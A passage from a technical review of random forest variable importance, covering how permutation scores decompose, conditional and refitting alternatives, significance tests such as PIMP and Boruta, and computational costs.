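As before, $m$ is the true regression function and $X^{(j)}$ the feature vector with an independent draw of $X_j$. Two averages are needed. The first, $\bar m=E[m(X)\mid X_{-j}]$, is the best prediction from the other features, and it averages over the values of $X_j$ that actually occur with them. The second, $\tilde m=E[m(X^{(j)})\mid X_{-j}]$, averages over all values of $X_j$ in the data, however implausible. The per-tree score then converges to

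$$E\left[(m(X)-m(X^{(j)}))^2\right]=\underbrace{E\left[(m(X)-\bar m)^2\right]}_{\text{loss}}+\underbrace{E\left[(m(X^{(j)})-\tilde m)^2\right]}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{E\left[(\bar m-\tilde m)^2\right]}_{\text{shift}}.$$

The cross terms vanish because, given the other features, the true and shuffled values of $X_j$ are independent.

The loss term is the increase in squared error when the best possible model cannot use $X_j$. Dividing this by the variance of the response gives the total Sobol index, a standard measure in sensitivity analysis. The spread term is the loss term computed for data in which $X_j$ is independent of the other features. The shift term measures how far shuffling moves the average prediction. It is zero for independent features and grows with dependence, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it.

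For $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, where both features are normal with variance 1 and correlation $c$, the terms for $X_1$ are $1-c^2$, $1$ and $c^2$.

| Correlation | Loss | Spread | Shift | Per-tree score | Forest-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |

The scores stay the same as the correlation changes, but they have to be interpreted differently. At a correlation of 0.9, less than a tenth of the per-tree score reflects how much worse a model would predict without $X_1$.

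The raw scores from randomForest and ranger, and the scikit-learn score on test data, converge to the sum of all three terms. The forest-level out-of-bag score in randomForestSRC has no spread term, because it averages predictions over many shuffled values. Omitting this term only halves every score in an additive model, but it can change the ranking when features interact. An example is $Y=X_1X_2+\sqrt2\,X_3+\varepsilon$, where all features are normal with variance 1, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $X_3$ is independent of both.

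| Feature | Loss | Spread | Shift | Per-tree score | Forest-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.19 | 1 | 2.43 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| X3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The per-tree score ranks $X_3$ first and the forest-level score ranks it last. Two analysts who use different packages could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the importance of $X_3$, even with unlimited data from the same population.

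Bénard and colleagues recommend the loss term for finding a small set of features that predicts well. If the goal is to find every influential feature, including those that duplicate one another, they consider the ordinary score quite suitable as long as the effects are additive.

### Shuffling within a grid of cut points

The conditional permutation importance of Strobl and colleagues keeps the shuffled rows realistic by letting observations exchange values of $X_j$ only if they are similar in the other features. The tree itself determines which observations count as similar:

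1. Choose the features to condition on, usually those correlated with $X_j$.
2. Collect every cut point at which the current tree splits one of these features.
3. Extend each cut across the whole feature space, so that the cuts form a grid.
4. Shuffle $X_j$ among the out-of-bag observations within each cell of the grid, and record the rise in the tree's error.
5. Average over the trees as usual.

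Suppose a tree splits on age at 40 and 62, and the analyst wants to score years since school. Persons 1 to 3 share a cell and can exchange values, as can persons 4 and 5. The 20-year-old might now be assigned 12 years since school, but not 42. Person 6 is alone in a cell and keeps the true value.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that the target is twice the loss term when the model is perfect and the conditioning is exact. The true and shuffled values are then independent draws from the same conditional distribution, so the spread term equals the loss term and the shift term is zero.

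The conditioning is only approximate. In the twelve-feature simulation, it brought the scores of X1 and X2 close to those of the uncorrelated features with equally large coefficients. It also lowered the scores of X3 and X4, but they remained above those of their uncorrelated counterparts. Strobl and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the trees, which still split on correlated features earlier and more often. The grid may also contribute, because a tree that splits on years since school but never on age has no age cut points. Its grid therefore has a single cell, and the shuffle is the same as in ordinary permutation importance.

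Conditioning can change some predictors' ranks while the strongest predictors still stand out. Strobl and colleagues compared conditional and ordinary permutation importance on 310 short protein fragments, using 104 chemical properties to predict whether each fragment binds to another molecule. The highest-scoring properties stood out under both methods, but the polarity at position three rose from 11th place to seventh with conditioning, passing two properties that were correlated with influential ones.

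### The threshold between marginal and conditional importance

The method needs a rule for choosing which features to condition on. The original implementation, in the R package party, tests every other feature for association with $X_j$ and conditions on those for which one minus the p-value exceeds a threshold $s$. With $s=0$ every feature qualifies, while with $s=1$ none does and the result is ordinary permutation importance. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, therefore interpret $s$ as controlling where the measure falls between marginal and conditional importance.

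They also found several problems with the original rule. The default threshold in party is 0.2, so a feature that is independent of $X_j$ still has an 80% chance of inclusion. The tests become more sensitive as the sample grows, so with 1,000 observations a correlation of 0.09 is enough for inclusion even at a threshold of 0.995. For two continuous features, the test detects only linear association, so it can miss a feature that is the square of another. Because party chooses the conditioning features once for the whole forest, the scores can vary a lot between data sets.

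For each tree, Debeer and Strobl's R package permimp uses the in-bag data to choose which features to condition on. It groups each feature's values by the tree's cut points and applies a chi-squared test, which can also detect nonlinear dependence. The default threshold is 0.95. The package works with forests from both randomForest and party.

They tested both versions in simulations where the response was $X_1+X_1^2$ plus noise and $X_2$ was almost exactly $X_1^2$. Ordinary permutation importance ranked $X_2$ above $X_1$. With permimp, the score of $X_2$ dropped considerably as soon as the threshold fell below 1, though not to zero. With party, it declined much more gradually.

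In these simulations, the relative scores changed mostly at thresholds between 0.8 and 1. Lower thresholds mainly shrank all the scores, because they produce finer grids, which leave each observation fewer others to exchange values with. In one setting with $s=0$, most cells contained a single out-of-bag observation, and the scores became small and random. Conditioning too strictly can evidently do harm with finite samples, although Strobl and colleagues argued in 2008 that it does none in theory.

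Debeer and Strobl recommend computing the scores at several thresholds, including 1, and looking at how the pattern changes. They do not consider any single threshold correct. A company choosing one of two new medical tests to use alone needs something close to marginal importance. If doctors will use a new test alongside an established one, conditional importance is more relevant.

Even the conditional scores do not recover the coefficients of a linear model. When Debeer and Strobl repeated the twelve-feature simulation with 200 observations, X1 and X2 scored higher than X5 and X6, although all four coefficients are the same size. With 1,000 observations, the order reversed.

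### Ignoring a feature's splits

Sobol-MDA, which Bénard and colleagues propose as a replacement for permutation importance, involves no shuffling. It removes a feature from the trees after training:

1. Send all training and out-of-bag observations down the tree. At each split on $X_j$, send them both ways, so that an observation can reach several leaves.
2. Predict each out-of-bag observation from the mean response of the training observations that reach exactly the same set of leaves.
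3. Average these predictions over the trees for which the observation is out of bag.
4. Subtract the forest's original out-of-bag error from the new error, and divide by the variance of the response.

Suppose a tree splits first on age at 40, then on years since school at 10 among the younger people and at 40 among the older ones. Ignoring the split on age turns the tree's four leaves into three groups: people who left school less than 10 years ago, 10 to 40 years ago, and more than 40 years ago. Persons 3 and 4, aged 30 and 55, then share a prediction. The other four are still separated by age, because years since school contains the same information.

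All the predictions are therefore averages for real people, and no row combines one person's age with another's school history. Bénard and colleagues prove that the score converges to the total Sobol index, even when features are dependent and interact. They recommend it for recursive feature elimination because it identifies the feature whose removal least reduces a model's accuracy.

The method depends on trees that split on both the feature and its substitutes. In the six-person example, ignoring the only split in the years tree leaves a single group with a mean of 125, so the tree seems to lose all its predictive power. A new tree fitted without years would split on age and lose none. Larger trees with more varied splits reduce this problem, but a small forest may still overstate how necessary a feature is. Some new groups can also contain no training observations, which leaves their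 predictions undefined unless the software substitutes another value.

### Refitting without the feature

The most direct way to measure what a feature adds is to train a second forest without it and compare the errors. The rise in error again estimates the loss term, which in a linear model with coefficient $\beta$ on $X_j$ is $\beta^2$ times the variance of the part of $X_j$ that the other features cannot predict.

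Some analysts prefer to shuffle the column and retrain the forest on the shuffled data, so that both forests have the same number of features. The retrained forest learns to ignore the shuffled column, and the analyst evaluates it on real rows, so the shuffle causes no extrapolation. In the ten-feature simulation, Hooker and Mentch compared dropping a feature, shuffling and retraining, and two methods that draw new values from the feature's conditional distribution. All four ranked the features in about the same order, and all gave X1 and X2 lower scores when the two were correlated.

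They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature had a high out-of-bag permutation importance but became quite unimportant after shuffling and retraining, probably because other weather and calendar features contain much of the same information. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest out-of-bag scores might have chosen temperature over year, even though year was more useful after retraining.

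Refitting shows what the learning algorithm can do without a feature, not what the original forest relies on. A forest might use temperature in most of its trees even though a forest refitted without it would predict equally well. The two forests also differ randomly, which can hide a small contribution from the feature.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

Every method that estimates the loss term gives low scores to features that can replace one another. Hooker and Mentch call this compensation. The most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain.

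The analyst can shuffle a group of features together, so that each row gets all of the group's values from the same other row. This preserves the relationships within the group but still breaks those with features outside it. Shuffling age and years since school together would never produce a 20-year-old who left school 42 years ago, but it could give a 20-year-old a retirement pension if pension income were outside the group. Removing the whole group and refitting the forest avoids these impossible combinations. Bénard and colleagues note that total Sobol indices also extend to groups.

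The scores of a group's members do not determine the group's score. In the model $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$ with a correlation of 0.9, removing either feature raises the squared error by 0.19, whereas removing both raises it by 3.8. But the group score does not show which member matters, and adding features to a group can never lower its loss term. Results can therefore depend on how the analyst groups the features, especially when correlations fade gradually from one feature to the next.

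### The June 2026 correction

Zhou and colleagues also remove correlated features, but they then add the feature of interest back and measure how much the accuracy improves. They choose the features to remove by their correlation given the response, which for classification means correlation within the classes. One version finds a separate set of correlated features for each feature, and the other divides all the features into groups by clustering. They remove features instead of shuffling them because several shuffled columns act as noise and lower the accuracy by themselves.

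The table shows the targets of the different methods in the same two-feature model, using squared error throughout.

| Method | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation, X1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation, X1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Refitting without X1, or Sobol-MDA before scaling | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 |
| June 2026 correction, X1 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.61 | 4 |
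| Refitting without either feature | 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4 |

In the last column the features are exact duplicates, so each has a conditional importance of zero. Deleting every feature with a score of zero would therefore remove the entire signal. Recursive elimination avoids this by removing only one feature at a time. The June 2026 correction instead gives each duplicate the full importance of the pair, so their scores add up to twice what they can explain together.

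The correction mostly raises scores. In data on liver patients, the ordinary importance of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that doctors use to detect bile duct damage, was close to zero. The version with separate sets raised it substantially, but the clustering version did not, because it grouped the enzyme separately from bilirubin, which is correlated with it. In heart disease data, both versions greatly increased the scores of age and sex.

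Zhou and colleagues judge these changes by medical knowledge rather than by simulations with a known answer. A feature can be medically important without helping a particular model, and a method that raises most scores will often raise those of medically important features. The method also favors proxies. In the twelve-feature simulation, X4 has no effect, but it would explain 62% of the variance if the features correlated with it were removed, almost as much as the 67% for X1.

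Conditioning on the response can also create correlations. If $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$ and all three terms are independent with variance 1, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of −0.5 given $Y$. When scoring $X_1$, the method might therefore remove $X_2$, even though $X_2$ cannot replace $X_1$. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that removing too much information makes the scores somewhat too high, but expect the error to be negligible if the remaining features still predict well.

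### Residuals and the quality of donor kidneys

Another approach shuffles only the part of a feature that the others cannot predict. The analyst predicts $X_j$ from the other features, shuffles the residuals and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues tried this on two features that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. The new points lay much closer to the data than after an ordinary shuffle, but some fell outside that range. The points stayed within it when the researchers converted each feature to a normal distribution first and converted back afterwards. They prove that the new rows then have the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal.

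Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, train a new forest with the residuals in place of the original feature. They wanted to know how much a donor kidney's quality matters for a transplant's success. Many available kidneys in the United States go unused, mainly because of doubts about their quality. Their data covered about 60,000 transplants between 2015 and early 2020, with 28 characteristics of the recipient and the procedure. One index, the KDPI, summarised ten facts about the donor.

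In the original forest, the KDPI had the second-highest permutation importance. US allocation rules tend to give better kidneys to patients with a better prognosis, so the index also contains information about the recipient's age and health. Wies and colleagues used a random forest to predict the KDPI from the other features and kept the residuals. The residuals' importance was much lower than the KDPI's had been, while the scores of the recipient's age, diabetes and expected survival rose. The residuals still ranked second, so the matching of kidneys to patients explained only part of the KDPI's importance.

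The result depends on how well the model predicts the KDPI. If that model overfits, the residuals are too small and donor quality looks less important than it is. If it misses part of the relationship, the residuals still contain information about the recipient. Wies and colleagues suggested predicting each observation's KDPI with a model trained on other observations, but had not yet tested this.

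They also note that their findings might support researchers who question the rejection of so many lower-quality kidneys. Importance scores alone cannot settle whether those rejections are justified, because the scores reflect differences among transplants, not the difference between receiving a transplant and staying on the waiting list.

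## Testing whether a score differs from chance

Neither importance score has a natural cut-off. Noise features get positive Gini importance, and in any one data set many also get positive permutation importance. Keeping the top 10% of features selects some even when none of them matters. Another rule assumes the lowest score arose by chance and uses its absolute value as the threshold. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, object that this threshold depends on a single score and becomes stricter as the number of features grows. They prefer significance tests but regard the existing ones as heuristics, because it is unclear which population quantity they test.

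### Three sources of variation

A permutation score would change if the analyst shuffled the feature again, grew the forest from another random seed, or collected another sample of data. The first two kinds of variation differ from tree to tree, but all the trees share the same data. The difference in error for tree $b$ can therefore be written as

$$D_b=\theta+\delta+e_b.$$

Here $\theta$ is the expected score over all possible samples, $\delta$ is the deviation due to this particular sample, and $e_b$ is the deviation due to the tree's seed and shuffle. If $\delta$ has standard deviation $\tau$ and $e_b$ has standard deviation $s$, the average over $T$ trees has variance

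$$\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{T}.$$

Adding trees shrinks only the second term.

### Why the scaled score fails as a test

Breiman and Cutler proposed comparing the scaled score, which is the average divided by $s/\sqrt T$, with a standard normal distribution. A feature is significant at the 5% level if its scaled score exceeds 1.645. If the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation between trees, $s$, is 0.05, the scaled score with 500 trees is 0.02/(0.05/√500) = 8.9. Growing 2,000 trees on the same data raises it to 17.9.

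The denominator leaves out $\tau$, so the test also gives significant results for too many noise features. Suppose all deviations are normal and a noise feature has $\theta=0$, $\tau=0.005$ and $s=0.05$. Its scaled score then has variance $1+T\tau^2/s^2$ instead of 1.

| Trees | Standard deviation of the scaled score | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 2.4 | 25% |
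| 2,000 | 4.6 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 43% |

With unlimited trees the rate tends to 50%, because the test then detects any positive $\delta$, however small.

In *Danger: High Power!*, Strobl and Zeileis (2008) simulated the test with one informative binary feature and four noise features. They varied the strength of the effect, the sample size and the number of trees (100, 200 or 500 for each of the last two), with 1,000 data sets for each combination. The test's power, or chance of detecting the informative feature, rose with the number of trees, which the user can choose freely. Power fell as the sample grew, and was zero when the sample was large relative to the number of trees. The raw score rose with both the strength of the effect and the sample size, as it should.

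The zero power is harder to explain than the effect of adding trees. A tree's loss of accuracy lies between −1 and 1, so with 100 trees the standard error cannot exceed 0.1, and any average above 0.165 should be significant. Strobl and Zeileis's explanation is that a larger out-of-bag sample widens the range of possible changes in accuracy. A larger sample widens the range for the number of misclassified observations but not for their share, so the software may have computed the standard deviation on a different scale from the average. Whatever the cause, the test's dependence on the number of trees is enough to invalidate it, and Nicodemus and colleagues also found this dependence in regression forests.

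### Shuffling the response

Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, estimate the null distribution by breaking the link between the features and the response. Their method, PIMP, works with either importance score:

1. Compute every feature's importance in the original data.
2. Shuffle the response, grow a new forest and compute the scores again.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
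4. Compare each feature's original score with its own scores from the shuffled data.

The p-value is the share of scores computed with a shuffled response that exceed the original score. Each feature has its own null distribution, so a feature with many categories no longer has an advantage from its inflated Gini importance. Shuffling the response also preserves the correlations between features.

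The resolution of the p-values depends on the number of shuffles. With 100 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.01. For 7,129 genes, a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would require p-values below 0.000007. Measuring p-values that small would take more than 140,000 forests. A faster version fits a normal or other distribution to 50 to 100 shuffled scores and calculates the p-value from the fitted distribution.

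The null hypothesis of PIMP is that the response is independent of all the features together. This can make the test too conservative for Gini importance when some features are informative. In fully grown trees, the scores add up to nearly the whole variance of the response. If a few informative features account for half of that variance, the many noise features share only the other half in the original forest, but they share nearly all of it in forests grown on shuffled responses. A weakly informative feature can then score lower in the original forest than in the shuffled ones.

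Hapfelmeier and Ulm's test avoids this problem by shuffling only the feature under test. According to *ShadowVIMP* (2026), the analyst grows a new forest after each shuffle and counts how often the shuffled feature scores higher than the original. The other features keep their effects, but the shuffle also breaks their correlations with the tested feature, so the null hypothesis is that the tested feature is independent of both the response and the other features. Hapfelmeier and Ulm used 400 forests for each feature. *Efficient permutation testing of variable importance measures* (Hapfelmeier, Hornung and Haller, 2023) replaces this fixed number with sequential tests, which stop once the evidence is clear. In the paper's simulations, these tests kept the false positive rate at its nominal level and maintained high power with considerably fewer shuffles.

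### A null distribution from non-positive scores

Janitza and colleagues avoid repeated shuffling by using the noise features already in the data. They assume that features with negative or zero permutation importance are noise, and that the scores of noise features are symmetric around zero. They therefore flip the sign of the negative scores to get the positive half of the null distribution. A feature's p-value is the share of this distribution above its score.

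The ordinary out-of-bag score does not satisfy the symmetry assumption. In the null case, many noise features had small negative scores and a few had large positive ones. Janitza and colleagues suspect this is because the trees train on overlapping data and pick up the same chance associations. With 100 features, tests using these scores produced false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

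The hold-out version of permutation importance splits the data into two halves, grows a forest on each, computes permutation importance on the other half and averages the two scores. The two forests share no training observations. In simulations, the null distribution of the averaged score was close to symmetric, and the score separated informative features from noise features about as well as ordinary permutation importance did.

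The simulations used measurements from five cancer studies, each with 60 to 102 patients and 2,000 to 7,129 genes. To test for false positives, the researchers shuffled the real responses. To measure power, they shuffled each gene's values separately to remove the correlations between genes, then generated new responses from 100 randomly chosen genes.

| Test | False positives at the 5% level, all genes | Power |
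|---|---|---|
| Hold-out scores | Close to 5% | Highest among tests with correct error rates |
| PIMP, share of shuffled scores | Close to 5% | Similar or slightly lower |
| PIMP, fitted normal distribution | Well below 5% | Lowest |

The normal distribution fitted badly because the null scores were skewed. Every test had low power, detecting fewer than half of even the genes with the largest effects. Restricting the data to 100 genes, 20 of them informative, raised power substantially. With so few patients and thousands of genes, the scores hardly distinguished informative genes from noise, so no choice of threshold could have helped much.

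The method needs many noise features. In the hardest setting, with 100 correlated genes, about 70 had non-positive scores on average, and the prostate cancer data had only 40 such scores. Forty scores and their mirror images give at most 80 values, so the p-values move in steps of at least 0.0125. The test still worked surprisingly well there, but Janitza and colleagues advise checking the number of non-positive scores when there are fewer than 200 features, strong correlations or a strong signal. Ordinary Gini importance has no negative scores to mirror, but the corrected version by Nembrini and colleagues does.

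### Boruta's shuffled copies

Boruta, named after a Slavic forest god, compares real features with shuffled copies in the same forest. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, call these copies shadows. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every remaining feature to the data.
2. Grow a forest and compute the scaled permutation importance of all features and shadows.
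3. Give a hit to every real feature that scores higher than the best shadow.
4. Confirm features with significantly more hits than expected if they were only as good as the best shadow, and reject those with significantly fewer.
5. Remove the rejected features, make new shadows and start again.

Boruta uses scaled scores but doesn't assume they follow a normal distribution. Real and shadow features in one run have the same number of trees, so adding trees does not by itself favour the real features. *Package {Boruta}* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2026) lists the current defaults as a 1% significance level with a Bonferroni correction and at most 100 forests. Features still undecided after that remain tentative.

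In data on ozone levels, the scaled score of one confirmed feature ranged from 4.6 to 9.0 over 48 forests. One of the three rejected features reached 2.3 in one forest, which would have been significant under Breiman and Cutler's test, but it scored higher than the best shadow in only an eighth of the runs. Kursa and Rudnicki also tested Boruta on Madelon, an artificial data set with 20 informative features and 480 noise features. Boruta confirmed 20 features and rejected 480.

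Boruta's repeated runs average over seeds and shuffles, but they all use the same data. A noise feature therefore keeps the same chance association with the response in every run, while the shadows get new ones. If no feature matters and all features are interchangeable, there is an even chance that the best real feature has a stronger association than the best shadow typically does. It then beats the best shadow in more than half the runs, and with enough runs Boruta will confirm it. With 500 features and the default settings, it needs about 70 wins in 100 runs, and the chance of this is roughly 30%. This calculation ignores the seed, which would lower the figure, and the removal of rejected features and their shadows, which would raise it. The Bonferroni correction does not prevent such errors, because it treats the runs as independent evidence about the feature.

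### Confidence intervals from subsamples

In *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, Ishwaran and Lu (2018) estimate how much a score would vary between data samples. They argue that zero is always an appropriate cut-off for permutation importance, and that the hard part is deciding whether a score close to zero differs from it.

A simple approach is to bootstrap the whole data set and grow a forest on each bootstrap sample. Each bootstrap sample contains duplicates, so when the forest samples from it again, one copy of an observation can be in-bag while another is out-of-bag. An observation that appears $l$ times in the first sample is missing from a tree's sample with probability about $e^{-l}$. Averaged over $l$, only 16.4% of the original observations are truly out-of-bag, instead of the usual 36.8%. Restricting the calculation to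 these observations avoids this problem but leaves less data for scoring.

Ishwaran and Lu therefore draw small subsamples of $b$ observations without replacement, grow a new forest on each and compute its importance scores. If $I_k$ is a feature's score in subsample $k$ and $\bar I$ is the average over $K$ subsamples, the estimated variance of the score from all $n$ observations is

$$\hat v=\frac bn\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(I_k-\bar I)^2.$$

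The factor $b/n$ corrects for the smaller samples. For example, with $n=250$ and $b=16$, a standard deviation of 0.04 between subsamples gives a standard error of 0.04 × √(16/250) = 0.010. The 95% confidence interval is the full-data score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Small subsamples tend to underestimate the variance for strong features. A variant called the delete-d jackknife measures the deviations from the full-data score instead of from $\bar I$ and replaces $b/n$ with $b/(n-b)$. Both changes make the interval wider.

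In 12 regression simulations with 250 observations and 20 independent features, Ishwaran and Lu checked how often 90% intervals contained a feature's true importance. With subsamples of about 63 observations, the intervals contained it 92% of the time on average for simple subsampling and 97% for the jackknife. All the methods gave intervals that were too wide for noise features, which makes false positives less likely. With subsamples of 16, simple subsampling gave intervals that were too narrow for strong features, and the jackknife did much better. Ishwaran and Lu recommend the jackknife with subsamples of size $b=\sqrt n$, mainly because it is fast on large data sets.

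Ishwaran and Lu applied this method to 2,231 patients with heart failure, 742 of whom died during follow-up. Blood urea nitrogen, exercise time and peak oxygen uptake were the most important of 39 features. The interval for sex also excluded zero, although its importance score was only moderate. They found this especially interesting because sex is often underappreciated as a predictor of heart failure.

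### What the methods capture

| Method | Null hypothesis | Shuffle and seed | Data sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-score test | The score is zero | Yes | No |
| PIMP | The response is independent of all features | Yes | Yes, with feature values fixed |
| Hapfelmeier and Ulm | The feature is independent of the response and the other features | Yes | Chance associations of the tested feature only |
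| Hold-out test of Janitza and colleagues | Shuffling the feature does not make predictions worse | Yes | Yes, judged from other features |
| Boruta | The feature is no better than the best shadow | Yes | Only through the shadows |
| Subsampling intervals | None, but users can check whether the interval contains zero | Yes | Yes |

The hold-out test captures sampling variation without new samples because each noise feature has its own chance association with the response. If the noise features are similar to one another, the spread of their scores approximates how much one noise feature's score would vary across samples. This similarity is plausible for thousands of gene measurements on the same scale, but less so for a table that mixes age, sex and postcode.

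*Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* (Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak, 2017) compared Boruta, the hold-out test, PIMP and other methods on simulated and real molecular data. Boruta had the highest power in the simulations. *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (Kursa, 2014) compared four forest-based methods on gene data. Forests trained on the selected genes were equally accurate whichever method had chosen them, but the methods differed substantially in how stable their selections were and how many genes they selected, with Boruta selecting the most. A forest can predict well with some noise features included, so equal accuracy does not show that the extra genes were relevant.

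### Why a proxy feature can be significant

A significant score is evidence that a feature helps the forest predict the response, but a feature that is only a proxy can help too. In the twelve-feature simulation of Strobl and colleagues, X4 has no effect on the response but has a correlation of 0.78 with it. Its high score reflects that real correlation, so an accurate confidence interval should exclude zero. More data narrows the interval and makes the proxy more clearly significant, unless the added data also makes the forest rely on the features that do affect the response.

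Janitza and colleagues saw this when they kept the real correlations between genes. In many settings, their test selected far more than 5% of the genes with a coefficient of zero. They define a relevant feature as one that improves predictions, even if only through its correlation with an influential feature, so they do not count these genes as false positives. They expect the test would select fewer of these genes if it used conditional permutation importance.

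Boruta is designed to find every relevant feature rather than the smallest useful set, so it also selects proxies. The package includes a small data set in which the response is the exclusive-or of two features, A and B. The data set also contains three noise features and the features "not A", "A or B" and "A and B", which are redundant once A and B are known. Kursa and Rudnicki state that a method of this kind should reject only the noise features and select the other five.

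Excluding proxies requires a different null hypothesis, that the feature is independent of the response given all the other features. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) tests this hypothesis for any fitted model, including random forests. One of its simulations creates a null feature by adding noise to another feature, with a correlation of about 0.89 between the two. Selecting this noisy copy would be an error under this null hypothesis, whereas the hold-out test would treat it as relevant if it improved the forest's predictions. The paper also compares its method with the holdout randomization test, which sets aside part of the data for testing. With random forests, the randomization test did not reach full power because the model had less data to learn from and predicted less well.

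## Computing costs and use as baselines

Some tests for importance scores require hundreds of forests, so computing time often limits which methods an analyst can use. Researchers also run slow methods on less data or leave them out of comparisons. Gini importance and permutation importance are among the fastest scores to compute, which is one reason so many papers compare new explanation methods with them.

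### Counting the work

Gini importance needs only one addition per split, because the split search has already computed the impurity decrease. A bootstrap sample of 10,000 draws from 10,000 observations contains about 6,320 distinct observations. A fully grown tree therefore has at most about 6,300 splits, and a forest of 500 trees needs at most about 3 million additions.

Permutation importance sends each tree's out-of-bag observations down the tree again for every feature. With $T$ trees, $p$ features and $n$ observations, the number of extra passes is about

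$$T\times p\times 0.368\,n.$$

For 500 trees, 100 features and 10,000 observations, this gives 184 million passes. If an observation goes through 15 splits before reaching a leaf, the total is about 2.8 billion comparisons, or almost 900 for each addition in Gini importance.

That ratio exaggerates the practical difference, because both scores require growing a forest first. Suppose mtry is 10 and the software sorts the values again at every node. Each of a tree's 15 levels involves sorting ten features for up to 6,320 observations, at roughly seven comparisons per value. For 500 trees, the total is 500 × 15 × 10 × 6,320 × 7, or about 3.3 billion comparisons. Permutation importance therefore nearly doubles the computation for the whole analysis. The proportional increase is larger in programs that avoid the repeated sorting.

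The relative amount of computation also depends on mtry, because growing a tree takes work proportional to mtry and shuffling takes work proportional to $p$. With mtry at $\sqrt p$, the usual choice for classification, shuffling takes 0.8 times as much computation as growing the forest when there are 100 features and about eight times as much when there are 10,000. With mtry at $p/3$, it takes about a quarter as much, whatever the number of features.

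### Skipping unnecessary passes

When software shuffles a feature, it can skip every tree that never splits on it. This saves almost no computation in the example, where a tree has about 63 splits per feature, but it can save almost all of it in genetic data. Nembrini and colleagues call permutation importance very computationally intensive for high-dimensional data, and one of their data sets has 380,157 genetic markers for 364 people. A tree trained on about 230 different people has at most 229 splits, so it uses at most 229 markers. For a forest of 5,000 trees, skipping unused markers reduces the number of passes from 255 billion to at most 153 million.

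Software could reduce the computation further by recording each observation's path through each tree. In the example with 100 features, each path tests at most 15 different features, and shuffling any of the others leaves the tree's prediction for that observation unchanged. The program would therefore need at most 15 extra passes per observation and tree instead of 100. The total would fall from 2.8 billion comparisons to about 0.4 billion and would no longer depend on the number of features.

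The trees do not depend on one another, so software can split both the tree growing and the shuffling across processor cores. Sixteen cores can cut the waiting time to almost a sixteenth, but the total work stays the same. Nembrini and colleagues timed importance scores using a single thread on a 32-core machine, so their times reflect the work each method requires, not how well each program uses several cores.

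### Repeated shuffles and larger forests

Each repeated shuffle requires another pass through the trees. The scikit-learn function shuffles each feature five times by default, and each time it sends all the supplied observations through all the trees. If the user supplies all 10,000 training observations, it makes 37.5 billion comparisons, 13.6 times as many as a single out-of-bag shuffle per feature.

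For the per-tree score, growing more trees is usually a better use of the time. Suppose a tree's seed and its shuffle each contribute a variance of $v$ to that tree's score. With $R$ shuffles per tree, the average over $T$ trees has variance

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(v+\frac{v}{R}\right).$$

Going from one shuffle to five lowers the variance from $2v/T$ to $1.2v/T$. In the example, growing and scoring 2.8 times as many trees with one shuffle each would take the same computing time and lower the variance to about $0.7v/T$.

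Importance scores also need more trees than predictions do. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, explain this using the example of several almost identical features. The choice among them at a split is arbitrary and hardly affects the predictions, but it determines which feature is credited. Breiman and Cutler sometimes grew 5,000 trees when there were many features and they wanted stable importances. Either score takes ten times as much computation with 5,000 trees as with 500. The random error falls only to about a third, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trees.

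Porvatov and colleagues recommend choosing the forest's settings for accuracy first, then adding trees until the importance scores stabilize. Finding good settings requires training many forests, so adding the extra trees only to the last one saves computation.

### The alternatives on the same scale

The table gives the rough total number of steps for the same example, including those needed to grow the forests. A step takes longer in some methods than in others, so only large differences are meaningful.

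| Method | Forests grown | Billions of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 1 | 3.3 |
| Permutation importance, one out-of-bag shuffle | 1 | 6.1 |
| Hold-out test of Janitza and colleagues | 2, each on half the data | 11 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 1 | At least 30 |
| Permutation importance, five shuffles of all training data | 1 | 41 |
| Refitting without each feature | 101 | 340 |
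| PIMP, 100 shuffled responses, permutation importance | 101 | 620 |
| TreeSHAP for all 10,000 observations | 1 | 7,100 |
| Hapfelmeier and Ulm's test, 400 forests per feature | 40,001 | 130,000 |

With 100 features, refitting requires 101 forests: one with all the features and one for each omitted feature. Using two seeds per forest to reduce the random differences between forests doubles the total. Removing every pair of features, to find features that can replace each other, would require another 4,950 forests with one seed each.

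The computation PIMP requires depends on the number of shuffled responses, not on the number of features. Janitza and colleagues used 500 shuffled responses and 5,000 trees per forest, or 2.5 million trees for each simulated data set, while their own test needed 10,000 trees. Because of the computing time, they ran only 200 repetitions of each simulation for PIMP, compared with 500 for their own test. They left out Hapfelmeier and Ulm's test, which would have required 2.9 million forests for each data set with 7,129 genes.

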